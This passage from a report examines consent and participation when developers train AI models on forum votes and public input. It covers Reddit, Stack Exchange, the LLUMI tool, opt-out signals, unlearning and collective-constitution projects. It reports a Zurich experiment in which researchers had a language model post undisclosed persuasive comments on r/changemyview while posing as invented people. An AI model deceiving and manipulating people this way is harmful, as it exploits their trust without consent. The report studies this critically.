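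It would also be hard to ask the voters. Stack Exchange's data dump leaves out their names, so a developer would need the company's help to reach them. Many accounts belong to people who stopped visiting years ago, and one person may have several. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Clicks to Consensus* that consent notices work only at the moment of collection, and don't work for data that a company already holds or data that involves several people at once. Old vote totals have both problems. Kyi and colleagues add that companies unable to get consent for old data often rely on another legal basis.

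An individual refusal can still matter to someone who wants no part in training a commercial model, even if the model turns out the same. But a voter who wants to change what the model learns, or to bargain over its use, has to act with others.

### Who could speak for the members?

Moderators are the obvious candidates to consent for a community, because they know its rules and a developer can easily find them. Stack Exchange's members elect their moderators. On Reddit, the founder of a subreddit usually becomes its first moderator and picks the others, and Reddit can replace them. In both places, members accepted moderators to keep discussions in order, and that role doesn't obviously include giving a developer members' votes.

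A dispute on r/schizophrenia, a forum about the disorder, shows how moderators can gain more authority. In June 2024 a British team published a study of posts there about receiving the diagnosis. The forum's rules required researchers to get the moderators' approval, but the team had not asked for it. After complaints from members and others, the researchers retracted the paper that December. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that the moderators then polled members on how to handle future requests, and the forum kept the approval rule. The moderators also introduced a tag that members could display to opt out of research, but later removed it because people didn't use it.

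Members may have left the tag unused because they were content to let the moderators decide, because they didn't notice it, or because they disliked having to display their refusal beside their names. The poll is better evidence of support for the rule, but it could reach only people who still visited the forum, and, as in an election, they chose whether to take part.

A platform can give or refuse consent for all its users at once, and Reddit claims the right to do so. *PETLP* (2025), a guide to using social media data in AI research, quotes a Reddit page for developers that forbids training on the site's content "without explicit consent from Reddit". Reddit's API terms instead require permission from the rights holders, but neither the page nor the terms mention asking a subreddit. Reddit also earns money when it agrees, so it has a conflict of interest when deciding on members' behalf.

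Decisions that give away more should require more authority. A refusal leaves members where they were and can be reversed later, but permission to train is much harder to take back. Moderators who follow a published rule can therefore reasonably turn a developer away on their own, but they should ask members before agreeing to anything. Even if the community agrees, individuals should still be free to exclude their own votes.

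### The experiment on r/changemyview

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI-written comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted such comments from dozens of accounts to test how persuasive a language model could be (dates from Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

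The model wrote as invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. It also tailored some replies to information the researchers had gathered about the person it was replying to. The researchers read every comment before posting it. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

The team told the moderators about the study only after collecting its data. It apologised for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have ruined the study and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. In April 2025 the moderators informed members and filed a complaint with the university. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators demanded a public apology and asked that the study not be published.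 They also complained that the researchers had added the tailored replies without a further ethics review.

In its first reply, which the moderators made public, the university said its ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher. It declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

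The university later said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. This explanation fits poorly with the formal warning. The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. But 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, according to the university, this advice was not binding.

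Reddit, which had not known about the experiment either, banned the accounts and made formal legal demands. The researchers issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish. The university's ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The moderators got most of what they had asked for, but only after the experiment was over.

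The case is weaker evidence about training on votes than it may appear. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was "very happy to provide data" to researchers who asked first. The moderator objected that these researchers had not asked and had manipulated members. The moderators contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's work, which had tested models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without posting there. Training on old votes is more like OpenAI's method, because it doesn't deceive members. The moderators' condition that researchers ask first still applies to both.

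### Votes from a forum for people in crisis

*LLUMI*, a writing assistant for people who answer requests for mental-health support, was trained on data from r/SuicideWatch. Its developers collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments. When they paired two human comments, they matched one in the top 2% by score with one in the bottom 15% that scored at least 15 points lower.

The university's ethics board approved the study. The paper describes informed consent for the paid raters who judged the responses. The researchers warned them about the distressing material and told them they could stop at any time. To protect Reddit's users, the researchers removed identifying details and did not release the raw data. The paper doesn't mention asking permission from the people who had posted and voted, or from the moderators, although it praises the forum's strong moderation as a reason to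 trust the votes.

This follows common practice in the United States, where ethics boards often don't treat studying public posts as research on human subjects. It is still odd that a stranger paid to rate about eight replies got an explanation and a chance to refuse, while the members whose judgments first trained the model got neither.

The members could also have improved the work. The researchers acknowledge that up-votes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" rather than what helps the person in distress. Regular members might have known which kinds of reply had that problem. For a second model, which revises a volunteer's draft, the researchers generated training examples with a prompt that ruled out suggesting a crisis line, because they wanted replies to sound less clinical. The forum's moderators and people who have asked for help there should be asked whether a tool for the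 forum should do that.

The project does aim to help the same kind of community, and its model can run on an organisation's own computers, so people's messages needn't go to a commercial provider. Paid raters gave the first version's replies 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 2.93 for the original Reddit comments. Members might well have agreed to such a project, which makes it harder to justify not asking them.

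### What do users expect?

Surveys suggest people care a lot about being asked, even when they would agree. Fiesler and Proferes (2018) surveyed Twitter users about academic research. Of 268 people with public accounts, 61% had not known that researchers used tweets, and 65% thought researchers should need permission. Yet 53% said they would agree if a researcher asked to use one of their tweets, and only 29% would opt out of all research.

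Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak (2023), in *When research is the context*, extended this work to Reddit, Instagram and dating apps. The 403 Reddit users in the study each rated 35 short scenarios, which varied who would use the data, what they would collect, why, and what they would tell users. The researchers included up-votes and down-votes as a less personal kind of data. On every platform, consent had the greatest effect on people's ratings. The survey dates from September 2020, before developers' use of votes was widely known, and it did not cover training a reward model.

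Newer surveys ask about AI training and find stronger opposition. noyb, a privacy group that campaigns against Meta's practices, commissioned a poll of 1,000 Meta users in Germany and reported it in *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) adds that 66% actively opposed the use of their data for AI training. In Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 90% of 212 members of the public opposed training on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 64% of 76 AI researchers and developers. Most respondents were European, and Loakman and Lin recruited them partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the figures don't represent the general public.

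These polls concern personal data and copyrighted work, which people probably guard more closely than their upvotes. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of forum voters about using their votes as preference data. The polls are a reason to ask voters before training, but too little evidence to assume that most would refuse.

### Permission held in common

Some communities already decide jointly who may use data about them. The best-developed examples come from Indigenous peoples, whose knowledge outsiders have long collected. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles respond to an open-data movement that judged datasets by how easily others could find and reuse them. Under CARE, datasets are also judged by whether the people they describe benefit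 from them and can govern them.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, put similar ideas into a licence. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. Its Kaitiakitanga licence is named after a Māori word for guardianship, and Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Anyone who wants to use them must ask Te Hiku, which considers whether the use would benefit Māori. Te Hiku has used the recordings to build its own speech tools.

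The arrangement works because Te Hiku holds the recordings, and because the local tribes it belongs to had institutions long before the data existed. A subreddit has neither advantage, since Reddit holds the votes and nobody has chosen the moderators to guard them. Even Te Hiku can protect only the copies it controls. The training data for Whisper, the speech-recognition model OpenAI released in 2022, included 1,381 hours of audio collected from the web and labelled as Māori. Te Hiku objected that others were again profiting from the language without Māori consent.

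A community that has no guardian could use a data trust, in which people place their data, or their rights over it, with trustees who have a legal duty to act in their interests. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed creating many such trusts so that people could choose one whose terms they liked. Members of a subreddit could give a trust their vote histories, which Reddit supplies on request. In California, people can authorise an agent to make some data requests for them, so the trust might make some of these requests itself.

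Such a trust could sell or lend records that show which votes came from the same person, information that public totals lack. But it would have little power to refuse, because a developer that rejected its terms could still train on the totals, which already include members' votes. The trust could prevent that only if the platform agreed to leave those votes out.

Kyi and colleagues propose giving the decision to a "consent assembly". A regulator or company would ask for a decision on a particular use of data. The organisers would invite a random sample of the people affected and select a group that matches the wider population. This group would hear from the company and independent experts, discuss the proposal, and accept it, reject it or set conditions. The researchers suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support. A company or regulator that departed from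 them would have to explain why. In the researchers' invented example, an assembly refuses to let a start-up train on old photographs because people had uploaded them before such models existed.

No such assembly has yet ruled on real training data, but the design would correct some faults of a forum poll. Organisers would seek out people who seldom vote, and members would learn how a reward model works before deciding. Drawing a fair sample from anonymous accounts would be hard, however, and few subreddits could pay for the process. A platform with licensing income could, and it could also invite accounts that its moderators cannot reach.

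### Opt-outs and signals

Most practical tools let someone attach a preference to data without a collective decision. The oldest ones for AI training require people to find their own work. BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built a large dataset of public code for training models. Programmers can enter their user name from the code-sharing site GitHub on a web page to see which of their projects are in the dataset. They can then request removal, and BigCode leaves those projects out of the next version.

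Before training its StarCoder2 model, BigCode accepted opt-out requests until November 20, 2023. It removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 users and organisations, a tiny share of a dataset drawn from many millions of projects. Like the tag on r/schizophrenia, this shows that few people use an opt-out they have to discover, but it is weak evidence of how many object. StarCoder2 was also trained on Stack Overflow's data dump, whose contributors could not remove their answers through a GitHub username lookup.

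In March 2025, the social network Bluesky proposed account settings to control how others reuse a user's public data. Users could separately allow or disallow its use in generative AI, bulk datasets and web archives, and the copying of their posts to other networks, or leave any of these undecided. Software would read these choices along with the data. Bluesky compared the settings to robots.txt, because they would rely on developers to respect them.

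Other signals let whoever runs a website state a preference. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a group on AI preferences in early 2025. Under the group's 2025 drafts, a website operator can say yes or no to training general-purpose models by adding a line to robots.txt or to the information the server sends with each page. A crawler is supposed to read the line before it uses the page. The group missed its first deadline, in August 2025, as members disagreed about which uses to distinguish.

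In June 2025 Creative Commons proposed "CC signals" for the custodians of large collections. All four options include credit as a condition, and three add another: support for the collection, a contribution to shared resources more broadly, or openness of the resulting AI system. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched that September with backers including Reddit and Quora, lets a site link to a machine-readable file of terms, such as a fee for each crawl. Version 1.0 followed in December 2025, when its organisers claimed the support of more than 1,500 organisations. Those were mainly publishers and web companies, which write the terms, and their support doesn't oblige developers to follow them.

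The table shows whether these designs could express "do not use our votes".

| Tool | Who decides | Could it refuse the use of votes? |
|---|---|---|
| BigCode removal | Each GitHub user | No, it removes a user's projects |
| Bluesky settings | Each account holder | Probably, because likes are part of an account's public data |
| IETF preferences | The site's operator | Only if the votes have their own web address |
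| CC signals | The collection's custodian | No, they set conditions for use |
| RSL | The site's operator | Only if the votes have their own web address |

Most signals apply to a whole page or file. Stack Exchange's dump has a separate file of votes, so the company could in principle label that file differently from the posts. But the posts file also includes each post's score, which is all a developer needs to build preference pairs. The IETF drafts leave another gap, since a developer could argue that a reward model is not a general-purpose model.

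A subreddit can't use the site-wide signals because it has no robots.txt file of its own. A simple remedy would be for Reddit to give each community a setting, with separate choices for text and votes, and pass those choices on to its licensees. Reddit already notifies them about deleted posts, so it has a channel for this.

Any such signal also needs someone to enforce it. Kyi and colleagues recall Do Not Track, a browser setting that let people ask websites not to track them across the web. It failed because browser makers adopted it half-heartedly and nothing made websites comply.

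### Refusing after the training

People often learn about training too late for a signal to help. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects complaints from social media, including one from a user who had just found out that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority (2024) warned that Meta may already have trained on data it buys from other companies, so people can object only afterwards.

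A late refusal is hard to honour because a model doesn't store votes anywhere a developer could delete them. Each preference pair slightly changed many of the reward model's parameters, and later pairs changed the same ones again. To remove a forum's votes completely, the developer would have to delete the pairs, train a new reward model, and then use it to retrain the chatbot. Deleting only the reward model would leave the chatbot as it was. If other models had learned from the chatbot's responses, some of the forum's influence would remain in them too.

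Researchers have looked for methods that require less computation than retraining the whole model. One splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. The developer has to plan for this from the start, and the combined models may perform worse. Other methods adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. That is easier to check when the data was a telephone number, because a tester can ask for the number. If a chatbot still gives blunt corrections after a mathematics forum's data has supposedly been removed, that tendency may have come from the forum or from many other sources.

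Full retraining is expensive but possible, and developers replace their models often. A community could reasonably ask a developer to leave its votes out of the next model and to set a date for retiring the old one. Stack Overflow says its contracts already require partners to retrain without its data if they lose access, so a developer can accept such a duty when the seller insists.

Copies of the data are harder to control. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about chatbots, uses public dumps of Reddit posts that run to December 2025, more than two years after Reddit closed the Pushshift archive to researchers. The study excluded about 181,000 posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, but nothing forces others who download the dumps to do the same.

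Objections can even lead people to make more copies of a community's posts. In November 2024, a Hugging Face employee published a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, then took it down after users protested that nobody had asked for their consent. Within days, other people had published larger datasets of Bluesky posts.

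## Which participatory arrangements have been tried, and what did they change?

People can also influence a model by helping to build it. Since 2023 several projects have asked people to write rules for a chatbot, rank its responses or rate pictures of people like themselves. None gave a say to people whose votes on an existing forum a developer had used. Two of the projects led to changes in the written rules for widely used chatbots, and in both cases the developer decided which changes to make.

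An arrangement is participatory only if the people who supply the judgments also influence what the developer asks, how it combines the answers or what it does with the result. Ranking responses isn't enough by itself, since paid workers do that every day.

### Disability organisations and pictures of their members

Image generators often portray disabled people badly. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a study led from Microsoft Research, describes work with three organisations that an international charity helped recruit. One represents people with visual impairments in Kenya, another people of short stature in Kenya, and the third people with dwarfism in the United States.

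Each organisation first collected 400 photographs that showed how its members wanted to be portrayed, and sorted them under its own themes, such as education and employment. A member of each organisation volunteered to lead the work. The group for people with visual impairments represents more than 3,000 learners at 250 Kenyan schools and colleges. Its lead held a workshop for 16 people, then consulted more than 50 others on visits to schools. After three months the lead could say what the community cared about most. For example, pictures should show a blind learner's hands in the right place on a braille device, and blind and sighted pupils studying together. A picture that got these things right could earn a high rating even if the device itself looked slightly wrong.

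The researchers then took 100 descriptions from each collection and had three image generators make a picture from each. The leads rated the pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The researchers had first asked them which of two pictures was better, the method used to collect most preference data, but the leads found many of these comparisons too difficult. If one picture made a disabled adult look like a child and the other left out the disability, a lead might think them equally bad, but a forced choice would still have recorded a preference. The leads also couldn't consistently separate how a picture portrayed people from how well the generator had drawn it, so the researchers used one overall rating.

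For each community, the researchers trained a small model, called a Community Scorer, to predict the lead's ratings. They tested it on 90 to 120 new pictures rated by the same lead. The table shows Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model and the lead rank the pictures in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. LLaVAScore, the best existing automatic measure, uses a general-purpose model to rate how well a picture matches its description.

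| Method | Visual impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, without the lead's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training on the ratings clearly helped. The advantage over LLaVAScore is less certain, because it was not statistically significant for any community after correction for multiple comparisons. The scorer also could not replace the Kenyan lead. When the lead rated some of the pictures again six months later, the two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scorer's agreement with the lead was 0.24.

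The researchers also simulated a filter that would show users only pictures with a predicted rating of at least 4. Without the community's ratings, the model let through 95% to 100% of the pictures that the leads had rated bad. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of them and kept 69% to 90% of the good ones. The simulation used stored pictures, so it didn't change the image generators or any product.

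The researchers deliberately relied on one rater per community, appealing to Coyne's idea that some judges have authority to decide. But Coyne attributed that authority to representative groups whose decisions bind the developer, while the leads' authority came from their organisations and from months of consultation. That seems a reasonable basis for speaking on a community's behalf. However, no other members rated the test pictures, so the results show how well a model can imitate the lead, not whether the 3,000 learners would agree with the lead. The researchers could have checked this by asking a few dozen learners to rate the same pictures.

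The terms were much better than those forum voters get. The leads gave written informed consent, and each organisation controls who can download its photographs and on what conditions. But the researchers decided before the work began that the final datasets should be released openly, and the contracts asked the organisations to do this. The researchers also removed pictures they considered offensive, such as those that put a blindfold on a blind person, before the leads saw them. This spared the leads some distress but may have made the scorers unreliable on the worst pictures.

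### Online communities as partners

In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers develop and test models with online communities, which would be free to decline. They argue that this would lead to better data and fairer treatment. Crowd workers usually judge responses once and out of context, and an average of their answers may match nobody's view. Members of an online community know what it is for, and they already have rules, a place to argue about them and ways of reaching decisions when they disagree.

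One of their invented examples is a mental-health forum whose moderation software removes too many posts. Members can't agree on which topics are harmful, but after discussion they agree to put a warning on posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage harmful behaviour now. The researchers then add a model that distinguishes posts about the past from posts about the present. Voting would probably not have revealed this distinction, because members could only up-vote or down-vote whole posts.

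Under the proposal, researchers would start by reading a community's rules and guides, so that members needn't explain the basics to every new team. They would then discuss the model's output where members normally debate how to run the forum. As members found mistakes, they might revise their guidelines, and the researchers would update the model to match. The community would still have any revised guidelines to use if the researchers left.

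According to Zent and colleagues, r/AskHistorians and r/changemyview have already prepared for such requests by publishing guidelines for researchers that cover scraping and privacy. On other forums, written rules are a weaker substitute for consultation, because moderators write many of them and rules about how to post don't show whether members want a company to train a model on their votes.

Zent and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Discussions can amplify organisers and frequent posters while leaving out people who mostly read. Some communities are too loosely organised to take part, and others are tired of researchers. It is also unclear how a company could combine what many different communities want in one general-purpose model.

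The best precedents come from Wikipedia, where editors have prepared data for models that rate the quality of edits and articles, helped build those models and checked their output. These editors had a say in tools for their own site, which is different from having a say in a developer's assistant, even though Anthropic used the work of Wikipedia's patrollers as preference data in 2021.

### Volunteers who made their own dataset

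OpenAssistant avoided the problem of old votes by collecting new ones from people who knew what the votes were for. The German nonprofit LAION organised the project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, and more than 13,500 volunteers joined in 2023. They wrote messages as both the user and the assistant, and rated and ranked one another's replies. The first release contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

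Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the project merged their rankings with ranked pairs, the voting rule that chose the long proof in the example with 23 voters. Most developers don't treat merging rankings as an election. Volunteers could choose what to write about, but the organisers wrote the guidelines on what made a good reply.

The volunteers were even less typical of the public than Reddit's users. About 89% of survey respondents were male, and their median age was 26. English and Spanish made up about 70% of the messages.

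OpenAssistant trained and released its own models, so the volunteers' work did shape something people could use. The project ended later in 2023, but other developers continued to train models with its data. They didn't need to ask the volunteers, who had agreed to an open release. As on Stack Exchange, strangers could build on the work, and the contributors had no say in what they built. Unlike Stack Exchange's contributors, OpenAssistant's volunteers knew from the start that their rankings would train models.

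### A model that belongs to its community

In *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath argue that communities should keep control of a model after its release. They work for Sentient, which is building a platform where community-owned models would earn money, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Their first model, Dobby, is a version of Meta's Llama trained to favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency, even when users try to talk it out of those views.

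Sentient says that Dobby reflects its community's consensus, but the evidence is thin. Oh and colleagues say only that the campaign to collect people's views was "small-scale". They supplemented the results with AI-generated examples and material based on Sentient's white paper. In future, they want software to combine members' views automatically, giving more weight to people with a larger financial stake. That would be more like a shareholders' meeting than a forum, where members can't buy extra votes.

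Sentient's most useful idea concerns enforcement. Once a model is free to download, its owners can't easily stop a company from retraining it with different values. Sentient therefore trains each model to give unusual answers to thousands of secret questions. If a company's chatbot gives those answers, the owners have evidence that it is running a copy of their model. The company would pay a deposit before downloading the model and forfeit the deposit if it broke the agreement. A community of voters could in principle protect its own model this way, but not a model that someone else has trained on its votes. The owners would also depend on Sentient, whose platform checks the evidence and records how often companies use the model.

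### A thousand Americans write a constitution

The other projects recruited from the general public rather than from a single community. The best known is an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Participants wrote general principles and voted on them instead of choosing between responses.

Anthropic could train a model on such principles using Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model reads two responses and picks the one that better follows a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Its choices become preference pairs for training. The full list of principles is called the constitution, and a single sentence in it can influence many pairs.

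In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced Anthropic's list of principles with one from the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275.

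To choose among these, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement $s$ was the share of group A that agreed with it multiplied by the share of group B that agreed:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

A statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution. If it was equally popular in both groups, about 85% of each had to agree, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. A statement backed by 95% of one group and 40% of the other would score 0.38 and fail. If the first group contained 65% of the participants, about three-quarters of all participants would have supported that statement.

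*Alignment as Jurisprudence* finds the experiment promising but calls it a kind of majority rule, which is not quite right because a bare majority could not get anything into the constitution. However, the score protects only the groups that Polis detects. If a small minority, such as blind people, were spread evenly across both groups, a statement could pass even if all of them objected.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used the public's version and the other used the version behind Anthropic's Claude. About half the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities.

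The two models performed almost equally well on general knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, including disability. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful but slightly favoured Anthropic's on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

On questions from US opinion surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' views, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which shouldn't answer like a voter, so the lower score doesn't mean the model failed them. Copying people's opinions into a model is therefore different from building the model they want, and a developer can't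 always tell from forum votes which it is doing.

The experiment did not directly test whether the models followed their constitutions. Participants also influenced only part of the training, since both models learned to be helpful from the same human feedback. Anthropic did not release the public's model, but in March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. It published a new constitution in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that this document sets out Anthropic's own current thinking and will change over time.

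### Datasets that keep disagreement visible

Two later projects didn't try to reach a common position. PRISM, a dataset published in 2024, records 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants chose what to talk about, although the researchers steered some conversations towards values or controversial subjects. They rated the models' responses from 1 to 100, and the dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Developers can therefore see who disagreed with whom, which they can't do from Stack Exchange's public vote totals.

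PRISM found that the models people preferred depended on who was in the sample and what they discussed. A company that tested its model only on Americans might choose a different version than if it had also asked people elsewhere. The project did not train a new model, so any effect depended on how developers used the data.

Community Alignment, which Meta researchers published in 2025, addressed a problem that arises before anyone judges a model's responses. If the responses all express similar values, people who want something different can't show it by choosing among them. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, Brazil, India, Italy and France and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models did, so they had a model write sets of four deliberately different responses. More than 3,000 annotators in the same countries made almost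 200,000 comparisons.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison, these annotators were less inclined than Chatbot Arena's visitors to prefer responses that agreed with the user, possibly in part because they had a wider choice. But taking part gave them no say in how Meta or anyone else would use their choices.

### OpenAI asks the public about its rules

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and hoped to gather much broader public input. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English.

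OpenAI gave each participant 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four responses to each. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices without reading the Model Spec. The language model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same responses according to its interpretation of the Model Spec, and on average its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

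The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it applied the rules. If GPT-5 filled gaps in the Model Spec with what people usually like, its judgments would match participants' even on points the document doesn't cover.

OpenAI used two methods to find changes that would bring the rules closer to participants' views. In one, a language model examined the disagreements, drafted new rules and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules. The researcher noticed things the model missed, including that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But relying on a researcher doesn't scale well to larger groups.

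OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names two that OpenAI did not adopt, one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences and one to allow erotica for adults. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant, and it did not measure how the changes affected a model's behaviour.

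*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same study to examine why people preferred some responses to others. Participants had rated six prepared criteria for each prompt on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. This produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, for instance, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

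To check the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in slightly more than 60% of comparisons. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. Individuals often disagree, so no single score could predict all their choices.

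The team's formula favoured the prepared criteria over participants' own. It multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it. A prepared criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average would count for 6 × 2 = 12. A participant's own criterion could count for at most 10, the highest possible rating, because nobody else saw it or rated it.

A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which removes some disagreements. For a prompt on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the Islamic context. The short list includes neither request. Hitzig and colleagues also published the full list, so readers can see what was left out. They used the criteria to compare models from the GPT-5 family, not to train a new one.

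### Participation washing

Critics use the term "participation washing" for presenting consultation as if it were shared power. Zent and colleagues cite a version of this charge by Mona Sloane and colleagues, who argue that participation in machine learning is "necessarily extractive" because developers want systems that work for many more people than took part, so the participants' work mostly benefits others.

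A good test of a participatory arrangement is whether participants set the agenda or only responded to it. The table shows the result for each project that collected people's judgments.

| Project and participants | Who chose the questions? | How were the answers combined? | Did a released model change? | Who had the final word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Scorers: three disability organisations | Organisations chose themes, researchers chose test pictures | One lead spoke for each community | No | Researchers, but organisations control their photographs |
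| OpenAssistant: 13,500 volunteers | Volunteers, within the organisers' guidelines | Ranked pairs | Yes, its own models | Organisers |
| Dobby: a "small-scale" campaign | Sentient | Training on the collected data | Yes, its own model | Sentient |
| Collective Constitutional AI: 1,002 US adults | Participants, after 21 sample statements | Agreement across two groups | One principle in Claude 3 | Anthropic |
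| PRISM: 1,500 people from 75 countries | Mostly participants | Kept separate | No | Researchers |
| Community Alignment: over 3,000 people in five countries | Researchers and annotators | Kept separate | None known | Researchers |
| OpenAI's collective alignment: about 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | A model and staff looked for shared views | Rules changed, effect on models not measured | OpenAI |

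The charge is weakest against Community Scorers. The organisations decided what good representation meant before anyone trained a model, and the leads' difficulties changed the form of the questions. But the organisations influenced only the scorer and had no say over the companies whose image generators had made the bad pictures.

OpenAssistant's volunteers also did much more than answer questions, and they got the open models they had signed up to build. The charge fits Dobby better, since a company that calls a model loyal to its community should at least explain who belongs to that community and how it found out what they wanted.

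In Collective Constitutional AI, participants wrote most of the statements, but the researchers controlled which ones reached the vote and the constitution. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything. That was a fair technical reason in 2023, but an assistant that can send emails could now do it, so participants in a new vote should be able to decide whether it should. The researchers also set the threshold for inclusion at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They disclosed all these choices and published the votes, so others can test what a different threshold would have done.

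PRISM and Community Alignment had the narrower aim of recording differences between people. Both achieved it, but neither gave participants any power over a model. A developer would mislead people by citing such a dataset as proof that the public had approved its assistant.

OpenAI's project is the hardest case. OpenAI writes that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. But it selected the prompts, supplied all the responses and decided what to do with the results, and it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several things that can prompt a change. This is consultation, the second of the four forms of a say, which range from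 notice to veto. OpenAI also explained why it rejected some proposals, as organisations should when they consult people. It would be fair to call the study participation washing if OpenAI used it to suggest that the public had decided the rules.

### Expertise, cost and speed

Developers have reasons for keeping the final decision. OpenAI points out that its participants judged single responses and couldn't see risks that appear only across millions of conversations. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to every voter. This is a good argument for involving experts in rules about manipulation and other serious harms. It is much less convincing for questions about tone or how an assistant should portray blind people, because the people concerned are the experts on those questions.

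Participation also takes a lot of people's time. Each Community Scorer took less than three and a half hours to train on a single graphics processor, but building agreement with one community took three months. A company would struggle to repeat that for every community its models affect. Questionnaires take less time, but they give people little chance to learn about a problem or hear from those who disagree.

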